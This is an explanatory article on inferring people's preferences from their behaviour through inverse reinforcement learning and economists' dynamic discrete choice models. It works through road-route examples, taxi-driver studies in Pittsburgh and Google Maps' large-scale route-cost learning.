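# Inferring people's hidden preferences from their observed behaviour

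## What does it mean to infer preferences from behaviour?

Inferring preferences from behaviour means working backwards from what a person does to what that person wants. Economists do this to forecast how people will respond to a new tax, and machine learning researchers do it to build systems that act on a person's behalf. The difficulty is that the same behaviour can have several explanations. For example, a driver who takes the slower of two roads to work on most mornings may like that road, which follows a river. The driver may instead believe, wrongly, that traffic usually blocks the faster road, or may have kept a habit from before the faster road opened. Or the driver's van may be too tall for an underpass on the faster road, which the record of trips doesn't mention.

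The record of trips is the same in all four cases, but a navigation app meant to help this driver should treat them differently. The driver's preference is latent, meaning that an observer can't see it directly and has to infer it. Observing more trips will not necessarily correct an inference that starts from a wrong assumption. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, describe a person who travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk, when in fact they wanted a drink. Likewise, an observer who thinks the tall van could have used the underpass may conclude that its driver strongly dislikes the faster road.

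### A road network in numbers

Economists and machine learning researchers both describe such situations with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields and sets out the parts they share. A state is a situation the person can be in, here a place on the map, and an action is something the person can do there. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after an action. The invented network below has all three.

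| State | Action | Minutes | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Take the ring road | 6 | Open junction (80%) or tailback (20%) |
| Home | Take the river road | 10 | Bridge (always) |
| Open junction | Drive on | 4 | Work |
| Tailback | Drive on | 14 | Work |
| Bridge | Drive on | 5 | Work |

Suppose a driver can take the ring road, which takes 12 minutes on average, or the river road, which always takes 15. A reward function represents what a person wants by giving a number to each action in each state. If the driver cares only about time, the reward for each stretch of road is minus the number of minutes it takes. A discount factor multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step it lies in the future. If the factor is 0.9, a minute on the second stretch counts nine-tenths as much as a minute on the first.

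The value of an action is its own reward plus the discounted average of the rewards that follow. The ring road's value is −6 − (0.9 × 6) = −11.4, and the river road's is −10 − (0.9 × 5) = −14.5. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. This driver's best policy is to take the ring road every morning.

Now suppose that the driver values the river view at v minutes. The value of the river road rises to v − 14.5, which is higher than the ring road's value if v is above 3.1. An observer who sees the driver take the river road, and who assumes that the driver knows the network and picks the better road, can conclude that v is at least 3.1. But a second driver might not care about the view and might believe that a tailback forms on six mornings in ten, when it really forms on two. This driver values the ring road at −15 and the river road at −14.5, and so makes the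 same trip as the first.

The difference between them was the observer's assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the behavioural model, meaning the rule by which a person's reward function produces their behaviour. Every method needs one. The simplest rule is that people always choose the best option, but real people vary from day to day, so most work assumes that people are noisily rational. They choose better options more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to the exponential of each option's value. Under that rule, a driver who values the view at 4 minutes takes the river road on about 71 per cent of mornings.

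Rawat and Rust point out that the two fields interpret the noise differently, even though their formulas agree. Economists assume that the driver always picks the best action, and that choices only look random because the driver reacts to things the observer cannot see, such as a traffic bulletin on the radio. Machine learning researchers more often build the randomness into the objective itself, by adding a reward for varied choices. Rawat and Rust, who write from the economists' side, doubt that people care about such variety for its own sake.

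The inference problem can now be put exactly. The observer has the environment, which means the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. The observer also has the behaviour, either as a complete policy or, more realistically, as demonstrations. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them: home, river road; bridge, drive on. Given these and a behavioural model, the task is to find the reward function. Machine learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning runs the other way, from a known reward function to a policy learned by trial and error. In the probabilistic version that Steinhardt and Evans describe, the observer ranks every candidate reward function R in the light of the demonstrations D:

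P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀ | s₀, R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × …

P(R) is how plausible R was before the data were seen. Each later factor is the probability, under the behavioural model, that a person with reward function R would take the recorded action a in state s. Usually many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and no amount of data alone can solve this problem.

The givens in this statement are also stronger assumptions than they look. They are reasonable for an expert parking a car, because instruments can record the steering and braking, and a simulator can supply the transitions. Steinhardt and Evans contrast this with a video of two pilots in a cockpit, where the frames jump forward in time and a nudge of the controls is easy to miss. If someone attacks one pilot, who hits back by reflex, the observer must decide whether a reflex counts as an action that reflects the pilot's values before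 drawing any conclusion about those values. The observer cannot tell this from the video.

### Predicting, imitating and serving

People want the answer to this problem for different reasons, and the reasons differ in how much of the truth they require.

Predicting behaviour may not require inferring preferences at all. To forecast traffic on the river road, it is enough to know how often drivers have used it under similar conditions. Economists call models based on such patterns reduced-form, and models meant to recover the underlying preferences structural. A forecast can be very accurate and still rest on a false picture of the person. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that predicts this person's actions by assuming they enjoy boring tasks will be right 99 per cent of the time.

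The goal of imitation is a policy that does what the person does, or does it about as well. The direct way is to learn which action the person takes in each state, without assuming that the actions are good. Inferring a reward function can also help, even if it isn't the person's own. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat an expert as maximising an unknown weighted sum of known features, such as those that a driver trades off on the road. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but they prove that it finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert by that measure, which is all that imitation requires.

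Serving a person is more demanding than imitating them. A car that copies the commuter and takes the river road every morning suits the driver who loves the view. It also suits the driver of the tall van, though only by luck. The driver with the false belief about tailbacks loses three minutes a day on average and would be better off with a car that took the ring road. To serve all three, a system has to get their reasons right. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction, saying that whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's real ones does not fundamentally matter for imitation but is crucial for understanding a person. Ramachandran and Amir likewise list knowledge of the rewards as a goal in its own right, separate from learning a skill from an expert.

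Value learning, the attempt to have AI systems learn what people value from evidence, falls under this last aim. A system that copies people also copies their mistakes. It also runs out of examples, because software and people can take different actions. Steinhardt and Evans observe that a software agent would never perform most of the actions in videos and books, and that even the habits of drivers in the 1930s would be hard to turn into guidance for a self-driving car. Value learning researchers have in mind systems that would eventually be much more powerful than any human and act on a far wider scale, so there would be no human behaviour to copy for much of what these systems do.

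A reward function could help here because it can score situations that nobody has demonstrated. Suppose the city opens a tunnel that takes the commuter from home to work in 8 minutes. A policy copied from past trips has no entry for the tunnel, but a reward function can score it immediately. If the view is worth 4 minutes, the commuter should take the tunnel, which scores −8 against −10.5 for the river road. If the view is worth 7 minutes, the commuter should stay on the river road, which then scores −7.5. This is the sense in which Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", in a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

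Economists value the same property. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour gives almost no direct evidence of how people would respond to a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how car ownership would change under other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol raises total revenue from cars, cuts carbon dioxide emissions and leaves most citizens better off. These predictions are only as reliable as the estimated preferences.

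The same condition applies to the tunnel. Suppose the commuter takes the river road because they dislike tailbacks, and has no interest in the river. An observer who wrongly infers that the commuter loves the view enough to spend 7 extra minutes driving will still recommend the river road after the tunnel opens, because the error in the inferred reward function carries over to the new network. A wrong reward function can reproduce the driver's habits perfectly on the old roads, so it may do no harm until something changes.

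### From consumer choice to AI alignment

Economists began inferring preferences from choices because they were impatient with psychology. Early theorists of consumer choice had explained purchases by the pleasure that goods give, which no one could measure. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands describes the core of what became revealed preference theory as a requirement that choices be consistent. If a person chooses A when B is available, they should choose B only when A is not available. If someone's choices pass such tests, an economist can describe them with a preference ordering without knowing what the person thinks or feels.

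On Samuelson's definition, a driver who takes the river road when both roads are open simply prefers the river road, so the puzzle about the commuter disappears. But this leaves no room for the possibility that the driver is mistaken about the traffic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely not adopted this definition. The encyclopedia reports the philosopher Daniel Hausman's objection that many choices depend on what people believe their choices will bring about. Someone choosing a course of study, for example, acts on a guess about where it leads as well as on wanting to end up there. Some economists still hold that preferences are just patterns of choice. Anyone who wants a machine to correct for a driver's false belief has to reject that view and agree with Hausman.

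Control engineers reached the problem separately. They usually picked a performance index, a formula that scores how well a system behaves, and then derived the control law that scores best on it. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked the reverse question of which performance indices make a given control law optimal. He answered it for a narrow class of linear systems with a single control variable. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) asked by what criterion a person steering a machine is performing optimally, if they are. Their data were inconclusive, but they saw that the question needs limits, because any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some criterion.

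Economists call their version of this problem for sequences of choices dynamic discrete choice. The classic example is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*. Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month which engines to replace. The state was the mileage on an engine since its last replacement, and the action was to replace it or keep it. Rust used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses to infer the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions optimal, including the customer goodwill that Zurcher thought a breakdown would lose. In a footnote, Rust calls this the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, which is to find the best replacement schedule given the costs.

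Replacing an engine cost about 25 per cent more on the newer buses than on those from 1975, yet Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles sooner on average. Rust inferred that the newer buses' running costs must climb faster with mileage. This inference assumes that Zurcher knew the job, which Rust defended by noting that he had over twenty years' experience and good reason to want to keep the post. Without separate records of maintenance spending and breakdowns, Rust could not tell how much of the running costs came from routine upkeep and how much from the fear of an engine failing on the road.

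Machine learning researchers took up the problem under its present name, inverse reinforcement learning, with Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ng and Russell had two uses in mind, acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert and finding out what reward function a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Most of the engineering that followed focused on the first use. It is easier to show a robot how to clean a table or scramble an egg than to write down a reward function for the task. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, in Google Maps, used 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off factors such as distance, traffic and scenery.

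AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, adopted the second use and applied it to human beings. Stuart Russell, the co-author of the 2000 paper, became its best-known advocate. According to Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Russell proposes that machines should satisfy human preferences as fully as possible and learn what those preferences are from human behaviour. In a later variant, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the machine play a game together, and the person can teach as well as act. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to infer how much weight different agents give to different values. One of their two test cases simulates travellers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's, where correlations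 among the values make each traveller's weights harder to learn.

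## How do algorithms turn observed choices into a reward function?

Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning differ mainly in how they assume people choose. The earliest ones assume that a person always takes the best action, while most current ones assume that a person's choices vary from day to day.

In an invented example, a driver makes two regular trips and has two routes for each. A phone records which routes the driver takes over several months.

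| Trip | Route | Minutes | Turns | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 3 | 20% |
| 1 | B | 24 | 0 | 80% |
| 2 | C | 30 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | D | 25 | 2 | 50% |

Suppose the driver cares only about time and turns. Each minute lowers a route's value by t and each turn lowers it by u, so route A is worth −20t − 3u and route B is worth −24t. The observer has to find t and u.

### Assuming that the person never errs

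Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the person always takes the best action. The observer then needs a reward function under which no other action would have been better in any state. To check one state, the observer compares the action the person took with a single deviation, after which the person returns to their usual policy:

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

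Here a* is the observed action, a is any other action, and s′ is a possible next state. V(s′) is the discounted reward the person collects from s′ onwards by following the observed policy. In this version the reward depends only on the state, so the current state's reward is the same on both sides and drops out. V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so every comparison is a linear inequality, and a standard linear programming solver can handle them all together.

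The trouble is that too many reward functions pass. One that gives every state the same number satisfies all the inequalities, because no action is then better than any other. Ng and Russell therefore added a criterion for choosing among the solutions. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write out the resulting programme, which maximises

Σ (value of the observed action − value of the next-best action) − λ Σ |r(s)|

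subject to the inequalities and to a cap on the size of any reward. Both sums run over all states. The first favours rewards that make the observed actions clearly the best, and the second, weighted by λ, favours rewards that are zero in most states.

Neither criterion is based on anything known about the person. For example, the commuter who always uses the river road must value the view of the river at no less than 3.1 minutes. If the observer caps that value at 10 minutes and treats it as the only unknown, the programme returns 10 when λ is below 1 and 3.1 when λ is above 1, even though the behaviour is the same.

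The method can still work well when its assumption holds. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a simulated 16-by-16 grid with an optimal agent and known rewards. The solver took 1.65 seconds, and the recovered rewards led to the right move in 94 per cent of squares.

This fails completely for the driver in the table. Someone who always takes the best route would use both A and B only if they were equally good, which requires 3u = 4t. Using both C and D likewise requires u = 5t. The only solution to both equations is t = u = 0, which describes a driver who cares about nothing. Zhu and colleagues warn of the same outcome in behavioural experiments where the subject pursues one goal and then another, so that no single reward function makes every move optimal. They cut the record where the goal changes and fit a separate reward function to each piece. That would not help with this driver, whose goal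 is the same every day.

### Matching the person's totals

Abbeel and Ng made a weaker assumption, that the person is trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features but may not succeed. In their method, the observer adds up how much of each feature the person accumulates on average, discounting later amounts. In the example, one run of both trips takes 50.7 minutes and includes 2.1 turns on average. Any policy with the same totals earns the same reward as the driver, whatever t and u are, because the reward depends only on these totals.

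The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and then repeats two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a tiny margin. The output is a mixture, so the imitator draws one policy from the collection at the start of each run and follows it to the end. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states, which matters for a city with a few dozen features and hundreds of thousands of road segments.

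The algorithm uses the weights only to find the next policy. In the simpler of its two versions, the weights are the difference between the expert's totals and those of the closest mixture so far, so they shrink towards zero as the imitation improves.

Mixtures are also ambiguous. An imitator could reproduce the driver's totals by taking B and C on 50 per cent of days, B and D on 30 per cent, and A and D on 20 per cent, or by taking B and C on 30 per cent, B and D on 50 per cent, and A and C on 20 per cent. Rawat and Rust describe a refinement by Ratliff and colleagues (2006), who required the expert's policy to outscore other policies by a margin that grows with their difference from it. But no choice of margin helps when a driver splits evenly between C and D, because the driver's choices favour neither.

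### Allowing for variation

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, models the person as noisily rational. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(value/σ), where σ is the noise scale. As σ increases from very small to very large, a driver goes from nearly always taking the best route to choosing almost at random.

With σ = 1, the logarithm of the odds between two routes equals the difference in their values. The driver prefers B to A by four to one, so trip 1 gives

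3u − 4t = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

This equation has infinitely many solutions. One is t = 0 and u = 0.46, a driver who dislikes turns and doesn't mind how long the trip takes. Another is t = −0.35 and u = 0, a driver who enjoys being on the road and is indifferent to turns. More recordings of trip 1 would make the 80 per cent estimate more precise but would never distinguish these two drivers.

Bayesian IRL keeps every solution and ranks them by how plausible they were before the data were seen. It then samples reward functions in proportion to their plausibility after the data, which gives a range of answers. The starting assumptions, called the prior, can strongly affect the result. Rawat and Rust report Ramachandran and Amir's finding that the margin criterion from 2000 amounts to picking the most plausible reward function under a Laplacian prior, which favours small numbers and many zeros. With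 plentiful data from trip 1 alone, such a prior selects the driver who enjoys being on the road, because 0.35 is smaller than 0.46.

The even split on trip 2 means that C and D have equal value, so u = 5t. Substituting this into the first equation gives 11t = ln 4, so t is about 0.126 and u about 0.63. This driver dislikes a turn as much as five extra minutes, provided that the driver's beliefs about the routes are correct. Doubling the noise scale would double t and u but leave their ratio unchanged. The even split yielded nothing under the optimal-driver method, but here it is the more useful observation because it directly gives the exchange rate between minutes and turns.

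The drawback of Bayesian IRL is that it requires a lot of computation. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments, such as small grids.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the requirement that totals match and chose, from the mixtures that satisfy it, the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. For the driver, this gives B with C on 40 per cent of days, B with D on 40 per cent, A with C on 10 per cent and A with D on 10 per cent. The two earlier mixtures both implied a link between the choices on the two trips, which nothing in the totals supports.

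When transitions are certain, the maximum-entropy solution makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. As Gleave and Toyer explain, maximising entropy while matching feature totals requires one multiplier for each feature, in effect a penalty for missing that feature's total, and these multipliers serve as the weights of a reward function. The model of people as noisily rational therefore follows from a rule about what an observer should avoid assuming, and the derivation gives no evidence that people actually choose this way.

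A city has far too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination using the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. The sum in the second equation runs over the available actions. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is the largest of the Q values. The soft version is somewhat higher, because it gives credit for having alternatives. With σ = 1, two options worth −10 each give V = −9.31. The choice probabilities follow:

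π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/σ)

To find the weights, the algorithm climbs the slope of the likelihood, meaning the probability that the model assigns to the recorded trips. With σ = 1, the slope has a simple form:

gradient = observed feature totals − feature totals expected under the model

Each training step starts with a backward pass that solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights. A forward pass then follows the resulting policy to find the feature totals it would produce. Finally, the algorithm moves each weight in the direction of the gradient.

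For the driver, the algorithm starts with both weights at zero, so all routes are equally likely. The model then predicts 49.5 minutes and 3 turns for the two trips.

| | Minutes | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 50.7 | 2.1 |
| Expected at the start | 49.5 | 3.0 |
| Expected after one step | 51.0 | 2.3 |

The gradient is +1.2 for minutes and −0.9 for turns. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on minutes rises to 0.12 and the weight on turns falls to −0.09. The weight on minutes has the wrong sign, as if the driver liked long trips, because the driver spends more time on the road than a person choosing at random would. The model now predicts too many minutes, so the next step lowers that weight. After about a hundred steps the weights settle near −0.126 and −0.63, the solution found above. The likelihood has a single peak when transitions are certain, so the algorithm can't get stuck on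 a lower one.

Ziebart and colleagues applied this method to the road network around Pittsburgh, which has over 300,000 road segments. They recorded 25 taxi drivers for twelve weeks and described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each road type and numbers of left and right turns. They then predicted routes for 7,403 trips held back from training.

| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% right |
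|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann-rational (better variant) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy did best, but a model that used only travel time predicted nearly three-quarters of the distance correctly. The learned weights also included a 1.4-second penalty for every road segment, which counts against routes made of many short roads. This penalty probably reflects something the other features left out, such as the bother of junctions, rather than taxi drivers' dislike of segments as such, and a weight of that kind can improve predictions without being a preference.

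### Two kinds of noisily rational driver

Bayesian IRL uses the Boltzmann-rational model in the table. This model applies the same exponential formula as maximum entropy to a different Q. Skalse and Abate give the exact definitions. A Boltzmann-rational policy uses the ordinary Q, which is calculated as if the person will choose perfectly from the next step onwards. A maximum-causal-entropy policy uses the soft Q, which allows for variation in later choices too. The two policies agree on the trips in the example because each trip involves only one choice.

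The Boltzmann-rational and maximum entropy models disagree when choices are made in sequence. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from one place to another. Two share a first road and then fork, and the third is separate from the start. A Boltzmann-rational driver takes each of the two first roads half the time, so the separate route gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. Under maximum entropy every route gets a third, because the shared road is weighted for both routes it leads to. The Boltzmann-rational shares also change if the driver makes the same journey in reverse, even though the routes are still equally good.

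Equal thirds are sometimes the less realistic answer. If the two forking routes differ only in their last hundred metres, most drivers would probably think of them as one route. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) note that routes with shared roads have correlated values, and that transport researchers have developed a series of corrections for the overlap. An observer who omits these corrections may mistake an effect of the street layout for a driver's preference.

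Skalse and Abate offer a better argument for the soft Q as a model of people. Suppose one train journey is direct and another is slightly faster but involves several changes. A perfect planner takes the faster one, but someone who knows they sometimes miss connections may sensibly take the direct train. The entropy term roughly captures this caution.

The word "causal" matters when the environment is random. The 2008 method used the entropy of whole paths, which mixes the driver's choices with luck. Gleave and Toyer show that this produces a model of someone who seeks risk. On the commuter's ring road, the trip takes 10 minutes on four mornings in five and 20 on the fifth, or 12 on average. If each minute lowers the reward by 1 and σ = 1, the path formula treats the trip as if it always took 10.2 minutes, because it gives the slow mornings very little weight. An observer using this formula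 would overestimate the value of the river view by nearly two minutes. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey corrected the problem in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the person's actions, given what the person knows at the time.

### The economists' route to the same equations

Economists had derived the soft Bellman equations in the 1980s from their own explanation of the noise. They assumed that the driver always picks the best action but has reasons the observer cannot see. They write these reasons as a private reward ε(a) added to r(s, a), so the driver takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a).

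To turn this into probabilities, the observer must assume a distribution for the private rewards. In the study of bus engines, Rust followed earlier work by the economist Daniel McFadden and assumed fresh, independent draws from an extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Under this assumption, the average value of the best option is exactly σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), which is V(s), and the probability that an action is the best is exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/σ). Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the assumption is restrictive and that its main advantage is computational. A normal distribution would be just as natural but has no such formula.

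The entropy term, which is machine learning's bonus for varied choices, equals the average unobserved, or private, reward in economics. When the driver takes an action, the private reward in its favour averages −σ ln π(a | s), so it is larger for actions the driver rarely chooses. On trip 1, it averages 1.61 when the driver takes A, equivalent to about 13 minutes of driving, and 0.22 when the driver takes B. The average over all the trips is 0.50, which is the entropy of an 80–20 split. The estimation methods also match, because maximising the likelihood of the choices, as economists do, follows the same gradient as matching feature totals. Transport researchers have a third version, recursive logit, in which a driver picks the next road at each junction. According to Tran and colleagues, it uses the same recursion.

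The stories still lead to different advice. On trip 1, B is better than A by the equivalent of 11 minutes, because it takes four minutes longer but avoids three turns, each as bad as five extra minutes. Suppose a navigation app always sends the driver along B. If the driver's choices of A are slips, as in the Boltzmann-rational story, the app saves the equivalent of 2.2 minutes per trip on average. If the driver had good private reasons for choosing A, or really valued variety for its own sake, the app leaves the driver worse off by the equivalent of 1.8 minutes per trip. The recorded choices are identical in all three cases, so the app's designers cannot tell from them whether it helps.

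Tran and colleagues similarly warn that formal equivalence does not make the inferences equivalent. They add that errors in GPS records can look like randomness in behaviour. An observer who ignores such errors will attribute them to the driver.

### What newer methods add

The classic algorithm has to solve the soft Bellman equations at every training step and needs a list of all the states and their transition probabilities. In most later work, researchers try to relax these requirements.

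Some algorithms replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network. The reward function for Google Maps has 360 million parameters. Training with the gradient still works, but Gleave and Toyer point out that the original justification, which was based on matching feature totals, no longer applies when the reward is non-linear, although the method seems to do well in practice.

Adversarial methods avoid computing the expected totals. They train two models against each other, a policy that imitates the person and a classifier that is trained to distinguish the imitation from the real behaviour. The classifier's output serves as the reward for improving the policy. The earliest version, from 2016, produced a reward that was tied to the training environment. A simulated four-legged robot trained this way failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. A 2018 version, adversarial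 IRL, splits the classifier's score into a reward and a separate term for the value of where an action leads. The disabled robot learned a new way to crawl using this reward. The proof that the split recovers the true reward, up to a constant, requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state.

People's rewards usually depend on their actions too. Rawat and Rust describe how Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) handled this when studying readers of serial fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. A neural network processes the text of the episodes. To separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of later ones, the researchers set the reward for quitting to zero. This is a traditional economic assumption, and the separation depends on it no matter how much text the network processes.

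Model-free methods learn from recorded transitions instead of an explicit model of them. Several build on a shortcut that the economists Hotz and Miller published in 1993. How often each choice appears in the data gives an estimate of the choice probabilities, which determine the average private rewards, so the observer doesn't have to solve the whole problem again for every candidate reward function. Rawat and Rust report that Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) combine this idea with temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning technique that updates an estimate of value using each recorded step and the one after it. Their estimator is less precise than the older ones when the observer knows the right form for the transition probabilities, but it can be better when that form is complicated.

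Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) train one neural network to estimate Q and another to estimate the expected value of the next state, then subtract the discounted expected value from Q to get the reward. They prove that training converges to the best solution if the networks can represent the true functions and the observer already knows the reward of one action in each state. Oğuz and Bray (2026) reorganise the calculation to remove the inner problem, and report speed-ups of up to a thousandfold when a neural network represents the reward.

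*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the 2008 principle to very large populations in which each member responds to what the others do on average. Nobody can read a preference off a neural network's parameters. According to Rawat and Rust, Liang and colleagues (2025) address this problem by fitting a simple choice model to the network's predictions and interpreting the simple model's weights.

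Learning from recorded transitions still requires assumptions about what people believe. Rawat and Rust stress that model-free methods implicitly assume that people's expectations match what really happens. The commuter's false belief about tailbacks violates this assumption, so a larger neural network trained on more trips would still attribute the detour to a preference for the river.

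## How does Google Maps learn which routes people prefer?

Google Maps gives each stretch of road a score and looks for the path with the lowest total. Engineers tuned these scores by hand, starting from the predicted travel time and adding penalties for things most people dislike, such as U-turns and unpaved roads. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that learns the scores from people's trips instead. The method builds on earlier work in machine learning and transport economics.

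### Taxi drivers and the fastest route

People often don't take the fastest route. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) cite a study of 102 drivers in which only 35 per cent of 2,517 trips followed the route that a commercial planner calculated to be fastest. They also showed 21 college students in Pittsburgh a map with seven routes between two familiar places, and asked which they would take in six situations, such as rush hour or just after snow. No route got more than eight votes in any situation, and the one Google Maps recommended never got more than two.

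Ziebart and colleagues modelled Pittsburgh's roads as an MDP to learn what drivers care about besides time. Each road segment is a state, and each turn on to another segment is an action. Transitions are certain, because a driver who turns left always ends up in the street on the left. The destination is an absorbing state, where the trip ends and no further costs arise. Costs are not discounted, so a minute at the end of the trip counts as much as a minute at the start.

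Each destination creates a different MDP, but Ziebart and colleagues assumed that a driver's preferences, such as a dislike of left turns, don't depend on the destination. This let them learn a single set of cost weights from thousands of trips to different places.

A model with deterministic transitions leaves out chance. The commuter's ring road has a tailback on one morning in five, but such a model treats the drive as always taking 12 minutes. A driver who takes the river road because it is reliable will therefore appear to like something else about it, unless the observer adds reliability as a feature.

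The taxi study in the previous section used 22 features. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports collected every 15 minutes. They also gave each road segment its own adjustment to account for anything the features missed. With these additions, the model predicted the taxi drivers' routes much better than travel time alone did.

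| Model | Average share of distance predicted | Trips at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of past turns | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| Fastest route | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| Learned costs | 82.6% | 61.0% |

The model in the first row is close to a copied policy. It records how often drivers turned each way at a junction when heading for the same part of the city. It did worst because most combinations of junction and destination have few or no earlier trips. A model that learns drivers' preferences still works in these cases, because a driver's preference about left turns also applies at junctions the driver has never visited.

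Ziebart and colleagues wanted to recommend good routes, but they found it hard to assess the quality of a recommendation, so they measured how well their model predicted trips. Barnes and colleagues used the same kind of measure 16 years later.

### Considering every possible route

Transport economists usually listed candidate routes for each trip and fitted a model of how people choose among them. But nobody knows which routes a traveller considered, and Tran and colleagues note that a carelessly chosen list can bias the results.

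*A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, 2013) introduced recursive logit, which doesn't require a list of candidate routes. In this model, the driver chooses each next road by comparing the utility of taking it and the expected utility of continuing from there. The paper shows that this is equivalent to choosing among all possible routes at once, even though there are infinitely many because a driver can repeat a loop any number of times.

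Koch and Dugundji (2020) describe recursive logit as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. It uses the soft Bellman equations from the previous section, which become linear when transitions are certain. If z(s) stands for exp(V(s)/σ), then

z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, s′)/σ) z(s′)

where the sum runs over the segments s′ that a driver can turn on to from s, and z equals 1 at the destination. There is one equation per segment, and standard software can solve thousands of them together. Fosgerau and colleagues applied the model to a network with more than 7,000 links.

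*A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) presents the task as an inverse shortest path problem with noisy data. These models infer the costs from the routes people take, which is the reverse of a navigation app using the costs to find the best route.

The calculation can break down if the model allows every loop. Suppose a driver can circle either of two blocks before moving on, and each lap adds a penalty of c. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n laps, and with σ = 1 each has a weight of exp(−nc). If c is below about 0.69, the number of ways grows faster than their weights shrink, so the total is infinite and the model's driver never arrives. Barnes and colleagues had this problem with maximum entropy when penalties came close to zero, and prevented it by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

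To correct for overlapping routes, Fosgerau and colleagues added an attribute called link size, which adds up road by road like any other cost.

### Why the system learns costs

Google's system learns rewards instead of copying how people turn at each junction, because people turn in different directions depending on where they are going. Google's road network has about 200 million segments. If each segment offered three turns, a table of rewards would have 600 million entries, while a table with the probability of each turn for every possible destination would have 120 quadrillion.

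A neural network could replace the larger table, but Google would have to run it at every step of every requested route. Barnes and colleagues consider this too slow for many online services.

Using rewards takes much less computation. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that Google computes the reward of every segment in advance, on servers without access to individual trips, and stores the results in memory. Only the destination changes between requests, and for each request a fast search algorithm finds the path with the highest total reward.

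The researchers keep all rewards at zero or below, so rewards act as penalties. They use the noisy model of travellers only in training. The app always shows the path with the highest reward and doesn't imitate people's day-to-day variation. Under maximum entropy, this is also the most likely path in the model.

### Training on the world's roads

The demonstrations came from people who used Google Maps for navigation during a two-week period, so the app was showing them a suggested route as they travelled. Google's *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone* lists the data that the app collects during navigation, including GPS positions, the route taken and phone sensor readings.

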